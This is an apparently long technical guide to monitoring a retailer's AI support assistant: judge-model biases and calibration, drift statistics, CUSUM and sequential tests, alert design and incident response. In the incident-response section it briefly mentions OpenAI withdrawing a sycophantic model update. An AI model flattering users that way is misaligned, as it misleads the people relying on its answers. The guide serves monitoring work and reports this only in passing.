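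The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On its scale, where zero means no preference, three models favoured the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude favoured the shorter one by 0.12. The retailer can test its own judge by padding 50 graded answers with filler and checking whether the verdicts change.

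Position bias matters only when a judge compares two answers, as it might when the team is choosing between prompts. Among the judges Norman and colleagues tested, the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The team can expose this bias by running every comparison in both orders, but not by repeating it in the same order. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the judge with the worst position bias was also the most consistent with itself.

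A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same model. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7)). Pombal and colleagues found that mixing model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

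### Correcting for the judge's errors

Because the judge makes mistakes, the share of answers it passes differs from the share that are correct. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge will then pass a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

With q₁ at 95% and q₀ at 80%, the judge's score is 89% when true quality is 92% (0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 20%) and 86% when true quality is 88%, so a fall of four percentage points appears as three. With a judge as lenient as most of those Jain and colleagues tested, the same fall would appear as less than one point.

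Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take from a 1978 result by Rogan and Gladen:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a reading of 89%, this gives (0.89 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 92%. The denominator, here 0.75, measures how well the judge distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. When it is close to zero, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the result.

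Those rates are uncertain because they are estimated from human grades. A random sample of 400 conversations includes only about 32 wrong answers, and if the judge passes 20% of them, its long-run rate could easily be 10% or 30%. With this uncertainty included, the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is worse than the 1.4 points the retailer gets from the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they examined would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though one did on an easier benchmark.

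Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It uses the judge to find out whether the human-graded sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose staff grade 400 random conversations and find 90% correct. The judge passes 87% of those 400 but 89% of the whole week's 20,000. The sample was apparently a little harder than the week as a whole, so the estimate should go up. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++:

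estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on all traffic − judge's score on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the staff's. For this judge the best value is about 0.55, so the estimate is 90% + 0.55 × 2 = 91.1%. The judge's overall leniency or strictness affects both of its scores equally, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

The standard error is now about 1.0 percentage point. Without the judge, staff would have to grade about 680 conversations to match that. The saving in human grading shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends that the squared correlation between the judge's grades and human grades be at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The retailer's judge is just above the recommended minimum, at 0.42. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than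 15 human labels.

The human-graded sample has to come from the traffic the retailer wants to measure. Suppose the team finds in a good week that the judge's score is three points too low and adds three points from then on. If quality falls to 88%, the judge's score will be 86% and the team will report 89%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 88% because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it depends on the judge's error rates and not on the share of correct answers. The retailer can therefore use PPI++ for the weekly figure and the Rogan–Gladen correction for daily figures in between.

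The judge is most useful for detecting change. If true quality falls from 92% to 90%, the judge's reading falls from 89% to 87.5%. With all 20,000 conversations graded, that drop is almost seven standard errors, so the decline would be obvious in the first week instead of after about 12 weeks. This holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Rechecking the judge

The judge is often a vendor's model too, and the vendor can change it. Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on items of known quality before an announced switch. If the scores have all moved up or down together, the team can recalibrate. If the ranking of the items has changed, the team has to rescore old items with the new judge. If the new judge gives nearly every item the same score, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did, the team should not use it.

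To detect unannounced changes to the judge, Li proposes an anchor set, a collection of human-labelled items that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. Because the items and labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the human labels and the judge's grades must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, this method identified a new judge version in all 60 runs and a stricter judging prompt in 110 of 120. A common alternative, which runs an ordinary significance test on the gap after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. When the alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so the team should still check for a real decline.

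A new assistant model can also change the judge's error rates. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge two models' answers to biology questions. The measure q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, reusing error rates across the two models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Staff therefore need to grade some of the new model's answers when the vendor updates the assistant's model.

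An anchor set can't reveal problems caused by new kinds of questions. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people because the conversations have changed. A judge that grades answers about shoes well may not recognise a good answer about delivering a sofa to the fourth floor. The weekly human sample can catch this, so the retailer should keep it even if the judge has performed well for months.

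### Monitoring with few labels

This is still a small part of the research on monitoring. Among the monitoring goals that *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) collected from the literature, 18.8% concerned detecting a decline in model performance, and only 3.3% concerned working with few labels or none. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a newer method for continuous monitoring. It uses prediction-powered inference to combine scarce real labels with predicted ones, and alerts the team when average risk over time passes a set threshold. In the paper's tests, this method gave more accurate and timely warnings than methods that used only one kind of label.

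How a team divides its traffic can matter more than how cleverly it chooses conversations to grade. Li simulated a mild decline confined to one topic, with a cheap judge grading every item and a strong judge grading a sample. A single monitor for all traffic never detected the decline, even when the strong judge graded 30% of items, whereas separate monitors for each topic did. Li also tried sending more items to the strong judge as evidence of a decline accumulated. This was cheap, but for the smallest declines it did no better than sampling at a constant rate for the same cost.

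Dolin and colleagues suggest active labelling, in which experts label the most informative cases, often those the model is least certain about. This would suit the fraud classifier. It is riskier for the assistant, which may state last year's return policy with complete confidence, so those conversations would never reach a grader.

Some methods use no labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that looks for harmful changes in the data and ignores harmless ones. Its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied between runs. Like other checks without labels, it would miss a case where the right answer changes but the inputs don't, as with the shorter return period.

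### Agents that take several steps

The assistant is also a simple agent that can look up an order, check the policy and issue a refund. Small error rates add up over several steps. If a task takes five steps and the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes all five correctly only about 90% of the time. A grader who reads only the final message will miss many of these failures, since "I've refunded your order" looks the same whether or not the refund went through.

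| What to check | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Did the customer receive the refund she was owed? | Payment record, order, policy |
| Each tool call | Did the assistant verify the customer, then use the right order, amount and currency? | Tool log |
| Side effects | Did anything change that should have stayed the same? | Account and order before and after |

The assistant can reach the right result by luck. It might skip the identity check and still refund the real customer, but the same shortcut could later pay a thief. Each call can also look valid by itself while the result is wrong, as when the assistant retries after a timeout and pays twice. To find side effects, the retailer can list what a refund should change (one payment and the order's status) and flag any other change, such as a new delivery address.

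Ordinary code can do most of this by comparing records, which is cheaper and more reliable than using a judge. The judge is still useful where the right action depends on what the customer meant. Because the same request can produce different results, the retailer should run each test task several times with a dummy account and report the share of tasks in which every run succeeds.

### Privacy and the cost of looking only at totals

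To measure answer quality, a person or a model has to read what customers wrote. Support conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes the medical reason for returning a product. Removing names isn't always enough because, as Rao and colleagues note, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify the user. If another company supplies the model that judges the answers, the retailer also shares customers' conversations with that company.

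The retailer can remove personal details before grading, but graders need some of them. For example, without the purchase date, they can't tell whether the assistant applied the return period correctly. A program can replace the date with "37 days after purchase", which protects the customer better and still lets graders check the answer. The retailer can let only a few people see the full conversation, and they open it only when the edited version isn't enough.

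Another approach is to have a model summarise all the conversations and show staff only totals by topic. At Li's price for a cheap judge, one pass over the week's conversations would cost about $4, assuming short inputs, so the main drawback is lost detail. Rao and colleagues quote a description of this as a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". If the tool hides topics with fewer than 50 conversations to protect customers' privacy, a wrong answer given to 30 sofa buyers will never appear. For larger topics, a total can show that questions about sofa delivery have doubled, but staff still have to read some of the conversations to find out whether the answers were right.

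## Detecting drift and separating it from chance

Suppose a retailer's weekly totals show that questions to its AI assistant about sofa delivery have doubled. The retailer still has to find out whether customers' questions have really changed or the increase was due to chance, and whether the assistant now gets more answers wrong. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the notable challenges of monitoring. It is difficult partly because no single detector can determine both things.

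A distribution-based detector compares the inputs of two periods, such as the mix of topics in March and April, while a learner-based detector tracks the model's errors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) says that distribution-based detectors don't need the right answers but are more prone to false alarms. Learner-based detectors do need them, and they can miss a change in the inputs that hasn't yet caused errors.

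Inputs can change a lot without harming a model's performance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a neural network to read handwritten digits and then gave it digits distorted in several ways. For each kind of distortion, they tested 50 times for a 10% rise in errors. Only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. A detector that checked only for changes in the images could reasonably have raised an alarm for every kind.

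The reverse also happens, as with the shorter return period, so input detectors are most useful for deciding where to look. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a European training text, mentions a study by Kore and colleagues in which a drift detector caught a change in the data caused by COVID-19 that did not show up in overall accuracy. Such an alarm is a good reason to grade more cases, but it doesn't prove that the change has harmed anyone.

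### The population stability index

The most widely used measure of change in a mix of categories is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from banking. If pᵢ is the baseline share of category i and qᵢ is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose the assistant's conversations were 50% about orders, 30% about returns and 20% about delivery, and are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

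| Topic | Baseline | Now | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Returns | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one topic can't cancel out a fall in another. Delivery contributes almost twice as much as orders because ten points is a larger relative change for a smaller topic.

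By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, so the retailer would classify this result as stable. But the assistant now handles 2,000 more delivery conversations a week in place of the same number of order questions. If it answers 70% of those delivery conversations correctly, compared with 92% of the order questions, it gives 440 more wrong answers a week.

The customary thresholds for the population stability index have little basis. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who also named the index. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these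 thresholds without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

How often they do so depends heavily on the sample. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the distribution of the index when nothing has changed. For B categories and samples of n and m conversations, it is approximately

PSI ≈ χ² × (1/n + 1/m)

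where χ² is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which averages B − 1. With three topics and 20,000 conversations in each period, chance alone pushes the index above 0.0006 only 5% of the time. The observed 0.063 is about a hundred times that, so the change in topics is certainly real.

Suppose the retailer sorts only its graded samples, with 400 conversations in each, into 20 topics. The index will average 0.095 even if nothing has changed, and it will exceed 0.1 in about 40% of comparisons. With three topics and the same samples, it would almost never exceed 0.1. The alert limit should therefore be lower for larger samples and higher for more categories, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also notes.

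Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several cases to see how often the index would reach 0.25. With ten equally common categories and only 50 observations, it reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations although nothing had changed. With 500 observations and a real change equivalent to an index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. The false alarms are the more damaging result, because Lewis's scheme calls only for an investigation at 0.1, so an index that stays below 0.25 after such a change is arguably working as intended.

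Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations in each sample and an expected count of at least five in every category. They also advise repeating the calculation with different numbers of categories. The index cannot be calculated if a category is empty in one period, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. This happens when the retailer starts to sell furniture and compares the new questions with a baseline that has no questions about furniture.

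The team can merge small topics or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which still works when a topic is missing from one period because it compares each period with the average of the two. Switching would require new alert limits, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about an eighth of the PSI when the underlying topic mix hasn't changed.

With 20,000 conversations a week, a purely statistical limit is too sensitive. If orders fall from 50% to 49% and delivery rises from 20% to 21%, the index is 0.0007, which is above the chance level. Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that raises an alarm only when the evidence shows a change larger than a preset tolerance, such as five percentage points in any category. This is the same idea as a harm limit, but the retailer still has to decide how much change in topics to tolerate.

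### Numbers and free text

The team could sort quantities such as fraud scores or account ages into ranges and calculate the PSI, but the result would depend on where it drew the boundaries. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no boundaries. It compares the share of cases at or below each value in the two periods, and the KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

Suppose 80% of conversations had a fraud score of 0.2 or less at baseline and 74% do this week. If that is the widest gap at any score, the KS statistic is 0.06. A difference is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. For two samples of 400, that threshold is 0.096, so a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. For two samples of 20,000, it is 0.014, and the same gap is clear evidence of a change.

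The KS test would easily catch the fault in which account ages arrive in months instead of days. It is less suitable for topics, which have no natural order. Potgieter and colleagues add that the correct limit for categories depends on the baseline shares, so a team can't just look it up. The test also examines one quantity at a time. If new customers start placing large orders and old customers small ones, the distributions of account age and order size may both stay the same while the relationship between them changes considerably.

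Customers' messages need another step, because a computer can't rank sentences from low to high. The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* describes drift detection in four stages, which for the assistant would be:

1. Choose two periods, such as a baseline week and this week.
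2. Turn each conversation into an embedding.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are.
4. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce.

One common measure for the third stage is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity between conversations in the first week, plus the same average for the second week, minus twice the average similarity between conversations from different weeks. If these averages are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, the squared MMD is 0.50 + 0.48 − 0.92 = 0.06. It would be about zero if the two weeks had the same mix of conversations.

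To judge whether 0.06 is large, the team can use a permutation test. They pool the conversations, split them at random into two artificial weeks 999 times, and recalculate the measure for each split. If only three of these splits give 0.06 or more, a result this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

Embeddings can reveal new kinds of questions that no existing topic covers. But the result is a single number, so staff have to read conversations to find out what is new. The retailer also has to keep the embedding model fixed, because a vendor's update may make every conversation seem to have changed.

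### Adaptive windows

All these methods require someone to choose which periods to compare. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, and a long one dilutes a recent change with old data. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the length automatically. It keeps a window of recent results, which grows as long as nothing changes, and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance is likely to explain, it reports a change and drops the oldest data.

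In the simplest version, the permitted difference for a window of n results is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, and δ sets the risk of a false alarm. The n inside the logarithm makes the limit stricter because the method tests many splits.

This caution makes ADWIN slow to detect changes when data are scarce. With δ at 0.2%, it would need about 23,000 graded conversations after the change to detect a fall from 92% to 90%. At 400 a week, that is more than a year of human grading. Refined versions that account for the scores' small variance need far fewer conversations, but still months' worth. ADWIN is better suited to the fraud scores or the model judge's verdicts, which arrive 20,000 times a week. The team also has to keep its original baseline separately, because after an alarm ADWIN discards the data from the good weeks and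 the worse performance becomes its new baseline.

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods for handling drift, including ADWIN, on eight data streams. Six were artificial, each with 40,000 cases and three changes at known points, and the other two came from electricity prices and network traffic. When a detector signaled a change, they retrained a simple classifier on recent cases. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

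Six window-based detectors performed almost equally, averaging 0.60 to 0.61 on abrupt changes and 0.59 to 0.60 on gradual ones with the better of two classifiers. An adaptive random forest, which runs a detector on each of its many decision trees and replaces those that get worse, scored 0.94 on both.

The six detectors may still differ in quality despite the near-tie. Their classifiers did little better than guessing on four of the six artificial streams, and Khan and Sadaoui had set the window to only 50 cases. Poor retraining could have hidden differences in how quickly the detectors reacted. Still, the experiment suggests that the choice of detector can matter much less than what happens after the alarm.

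### Adding up small declines

The assistant has too few human grades for ADWIN, and the weekly limit takes about 12 weeks to detect a fall from 92% to 90% because each week is checked without regard to earlier ones. Five slightly bad weeks in a row are much stronger evidence of a fall than one, but the chart flags none of them because each is within the limit.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence. For the assistant, it is easiest to count wrong answers. In a sample of 400, the team expects 32 at baseline and 40 if quality has fallen to 90%. Each week it takes the number of wrong answers, subtracts a reference value between those two figures, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the team resets it to zero:

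new total = max(0, old total + wrong answers − 36)

The formula for counts in Bourazas (2026, *Statistical Process Control*) gives a reference value of 35.9, which rounds to 36. While the assistant is at its baseline, the sum falls by four points in an average week, so it stays close to zero. Without the reset, the sum would keep falling below zero during a long good period, which could hide a later decline.

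The alert limit depends on how many false alarms the team will accept. Bourazas's table gives a CUSUM limit of 3.08 standard errors, or about 17 wrong answers, for a rate of about one false alarm in 500 weeks, which matches the weekly limit. The table is based on a normal distribution, but counts of wrong answers have a slightly longer upper tail, so a limit of 19 comes closer to that rate.

In this illustrative run, quality falls to 90% at the start of week 4:

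| Week | True quality | Wrong answers in 400 | Minus 36 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 31 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 92% | 38 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 92% | 29 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 41 | +5 | 5 |
| 5 | 90% | 37 | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 90% | 44 | +8 | 14 |
| 7 | 90% | 39 | +3 | 17 |
| 8 | 90% | 43 | +7 | 24 |

The total passes 19 in week 8, the fifth week of the decline. The single-week limit, which requires 49 wrong answers, has not triggered an alert by then. Five weeks is also about the average delay, since the total rises by about four a week after the decline begins. In that time the assistant gives about 2,000 extra wrong answers, compared with about 5,000 under the single-week limit.

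The chart also gives a rough date for the change. Bourazas recommends taking the first period after the total was last at zero, which here is week 4. The team can then check what it or the vendor changed that week.

With a warning limit at two standard errors, followed by 1,220 fresh grades, the retailer would detect this fall in about four weeks on average. But each warning, true or false, requires about 100 hours of grading. The CUSUM is almost as fast and uses only the 400 grades the retailer already has.

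A CUSUM chart detects a fall of the chosen size at least as fast, on average, as any other chart with the same rate of false alarms, according to a 1986 proof by Moustakides that Bourazas cites. Its advantage over a chart with ordinary limits is greater for smaller changes. JMP's *Example of a Two-Sided CUSUM Chart* quotes a finding by Lucas that a CUSUM detects a shift of one standard error about four times as fast. For the assistant, where the shift is about one and a half standard errors, it is a little over twice as fast.

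Single-week limits still catch some sudden failures sooner. If the total is at zero and a week brings 50 wrong answers, the total rises only to 14, but the weekly limit triggers an alert at once. Teams often run both charts for this reason. For the retailer, that would mean about two false alarms a decade instead of one.

A more serious problem is that bad weeks can come in runs. An outdated help article may cause errors for a month, so a high count one week makes a high count the next week more likely. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38 when the correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.5. The retailer should check whether its baseline weeks were independent before relying on the limit of 19. If they were not, the remedy is to predict each week's result from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors.

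### Looking at the results every day

A team that uses an ordinary significance test has to decide in advance when to look at the result. Suppose it instead tests all the grades collected so far every morning and raises an alarm the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a standard two-sided test, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced looks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the team keeps looking indefinitely.

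Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with 1,000 simulated sequences in which nothing changed. They calculated an ordinary confidence bound at 100 points as each sequence grew from 20 to 1,000 observations. The bound should have been wrong at most 10% of the time, but it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

A team could divide its permitted error among all the looks. One scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined gives the i-th look a share proportional to 1/i², so the shares never add up to more than 10%. But the hundredth look gets only about 0.0006%, which makes the test very insensitive. The scheme is wasteful because it ignores how much each day's data overlap with the previous day's.

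Their own method uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the baseline error rate from graded examples and calculate an upper bound on it.
2. Choose a tolerance, meaning the increase in errors that the team can accept.
3. After each new batch of grades, calculate a lower bound on the live error rate from the confidence sequence.
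4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If performance stays within the tolerance, the chance that this test ever raises an alarm is at most the level chosen in advance, however often the team checks. A CUSUM also allows for repeated checks, but its guarantee is weaker because it only makes false alarms rare, and it will produce one if it runs for enough years.

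The stronger guarantee makes the test slower, and the tolerance has to match the change the retailer wants to detect. With a baseline of 8% wrong answers and a tolerance of two points, the test is not meant to react to a rise to 10%. The retailer can also use a fixed threshold, such as 10% wrong answers, which would suit its harm limit. The delay before an alarm then depends on how far performance has passed the threshold. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay varies inversely with the increase in average loss.

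The method is also slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period, because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. The more recent method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does the same. Suppose the assistant gives 8% wrong answers for a year and then 15%. The running average won't pass 10% for another 21 weeks. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This brings back occasional false alarms, and the amount of computing grows with the square of the number of observations.

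### Betting against "nothing has changed"

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a sequential test from a series of bets. For each new case with a known right answer, the test measures the model's prediction error and then finds the share of comparison cases with an error at least as large. This share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small values become more common if the model has got worse.

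An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets that small values will come up. One such bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, where p is the next value. A value of 0.1 turns €1 into €1.40, while a value of 0.9 turns it into €0.60. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching €100. The team can therefore check the balance as often as it likes and raise an alarm at €100. Fourteen values of 0.1 in a row would trigger the alarm. The balance in a fair game like this is called a martingale.

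The basic version of this test also raises alarms about harmless changes. In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues altered the mix of people in a survey of medical spending after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended, but the basic test raised an alarm. Their weighted version avoided this alarm by giving more weight to comparison cases that resembled the new ones.

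They also run a second test on the inputs alone, which helps identify the cause. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the model's training data, as with the first furniture questions. If only the main test does, the right answers have probably changed, as with the new return period.

To measure detection speed, Prinster and colleagues introduced harmful changes into three datasets and counted how many cases each method needed to detect them, averaged over 200 runs. They compared strict tests, which had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, with periodic tests, which allowed one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average.

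| Dataset | WATCH, strict | Podkopaev and Ramdas, strict | WATCH, periodic | Podkopaev and Ramdas, periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Among the strict tests, WATCH was three to five times as fast as the others. Among the periodic tests, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, so a team that can accept occasional false alarms gains much less from it. The weighted version was no faster than the basic one, but it ignores harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues later added a missing condition to one of their theorems. The correction did not affect the experiments.

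The retailer can't assume it will detect its own two-point decline after 116 grades, because the delay depends on the size of the change. These tests also had the right answer immediately after every prediction, but for the fraud classifier, even the fastest test would have to wait up to three months for the banks' verdicts.

### When there are too many alarms

A detector with few false alarms can still cause trouble if the team runs many of them. Once the retailer splits its eleven indicators by language, product and customer group, it may easily have 40. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every day, the team can expect

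40 × 0.01 × 30 = 12 false alarms a month

If 40 independent detectors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, at least one will raise a false alarm on about a third of days (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). If the assistant has one real problem a month and the detectors find it, about 12 of 13 alarms will be false, and staff will soon learn to ignore them.

Putting the indicators into groups, for example eight groups of five, and sending one message per group reduces duplicate messages when one fault affects several indicators. A failed refund tool then produces one message instead of five. Grouping barely reduces the number of messages from independent false alarms, which would still be nearly 12 a month, because these alarms rarely occur in the same group on the same day.

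To reduce false alarms, the team has to require more evidence. It can lower each indicator's false-alarm rate to 0.2%, so that each group of five has a combined rate of about 1%. Or it can require two indicators in a group to cross their limits on the same day, which happens by chance about 0.1% of the time. With either rule, the team will detect some real problems late or not at all, and with the second it would miss a privacy leak that showed up in only one indicator.

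Alert rules can vary with the severity of the problem. The retailer might choose five urgent indicators, such as privacy leaks and refunds outside policy, and alert someone as soon as any one of them crosses its limit. It could divide the other 35 into seven groups and send an alert only if two indicators in the same group cross their limits on the same day. It would list single crossings for the weekly review.

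| Rule | Expected false alarms a month |
|---|---|
| Each of 40 indicators alerts alone, at 1% a day | 12 |
| Eight groups of five, at 0.2% a day per indicator | 2.4 |
| Eight groups of five, two crossings needed | 0.2 |
| Five urgent indicators alone, seven groups with two crossings | 1.7 |

The figures for two crossings are optimistic because they hold only if the indicators in a group vary independently. Complaints and escalations probably rise together in any busy week. The retailer can check this by running the rules on last quarter's logs and counting the alerts in weeks when nothing was wrong.

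## Handling an alert: diagnosis, rollback and repair

When an alert arrives, the team knows that a number has crossed a limit but not why. It then works through seven steps:

1. Confirm that the signal is real.
2. Judge how severe the problem is.
3. Limit the harm.
4. Find the cause.
5. Repair it.
6. Verify the repair.
7. Record what happened.

Limiting the harm comes before finding the cause, which can take weeks. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends this order and advises teams to have at least one containment measure that they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet understand what went wrong.

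### Confirming the signal

An indicator can cross its limit by chance or because the measurement went wrong. For the support assistant, staff first check whether the graders, the model judge or the logging changed that week. They then grade fresh conversations or rerun the fixed test set.

A customer of OpenAI did the latter, according to a forum post titled *GPT-5.2 doesn't work with the Response API*. The customer's test, which extracts data from a particular PDF, normally produced about one error in 300 runs and suddenly produced 11. At the normal rate, chance would cause 11 or more errors about once in 100 million tests, so the decline was real. The customer had briefly seen a notice that OpenAI was using a default model instead, but couldn't tell whether this was related to the decline.

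The first sign of trouble may also be a complaint. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The retailer should therefore treat a cluster of similar complaints as an alert. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

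Confirming an alert should be quick when the possible harm is serious. If the payments manager opens five suspicious refunds and all five broke the rules, that is enough evidence to act.

### Judging severity and limiting the harm

The share of correct answers gives a wrong answer about gift wrapping the same weight as one about allergens, though the allergen error does far more damage. To judge severity, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has teams consider how far the problem has spread, its effect on customers and the regulatory exposure. Three severity levels are probably enough for the retailer.

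| Level | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger sees a customer's address; a burst of refunds outside policy | Limit the harm within an hour |
| 2 | Correct answers fall below the harm limit of 90%; one group of customers fares much worse | Limit the harm the same day |
| 3 | Correct answers slip to 91%; replies are slightly slower | Diagnose during working hours before changing anything |

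If the evidence fits two levels, the team should start with the higher one. The company may have to report Level 1 incidents to a regulator by a legal deadline, so the team should tell the legal department about them immediately.

Rollback is usually the best of the team's several ways to limit harm if the trouble began with a recent change and the previous version still works. It is not always fast or complete, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its sycophantic update. The previous prompt may also contain an outdated return policy, and the vendor may no longer offer the old model.

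Narrowing the assistant's permissions is useful when its actions pose more risk than its answers. The retailer can disable the refund tool or lower the maximum refund while the assistant continues to answer questions.

Having staff handle conversations is safer but expensive. They normally take 2,400 of the 20,000 conversations a week (12%), so taking all of them would multiply their work by more than eight. The retailer can usually send staff only the conversations on the affected topic, or have them approve each refund. If none of this is enough, it can switch the assistant off and show a contact form.

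A team that rents its model may also be able to switch to another. When a provider's GPT-5.3-Codex model returned intermittent errors in July 2026, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted requests and advised customers to select a different model. The retailer could switch only if it had already tested a substitute with its own prompts and tools.

Engineers often restore the service before repairing the fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of all the incidents with a code fix. They resolved 15.2% with a rollback and 22.4% with improvised measures such as blocking a malicious user.

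The team should agree beforehand on who can order these measures, and that person must be reachable at night too. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and the legal department is consulted.

### Finding the cause

The team should check the other layers before the model, even though the model produced the bad answer.

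| Layer | What to check | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent changes | Everything that changed shortly before the trouble began | Failures start within hours of a change |
| Data feeds | Help articles, order records, units, missing fields | Failures involve the same article or field |
| Prompts and settings | Instructions, search settings, filters, reasoning effort | Failed conversations succeed with the old settings |
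| Serving | Servers, regions, timeouts, truncated replies | Failures cluster on certain servers or at certain hours |
| Vendor version | Model name in the response, vendor's status page | Fixed test score falls although the retailer changed nothing |
| User mix | Topics, languages, sales campaigns, attacks | Live quality falls but the fixed test score doesn't |
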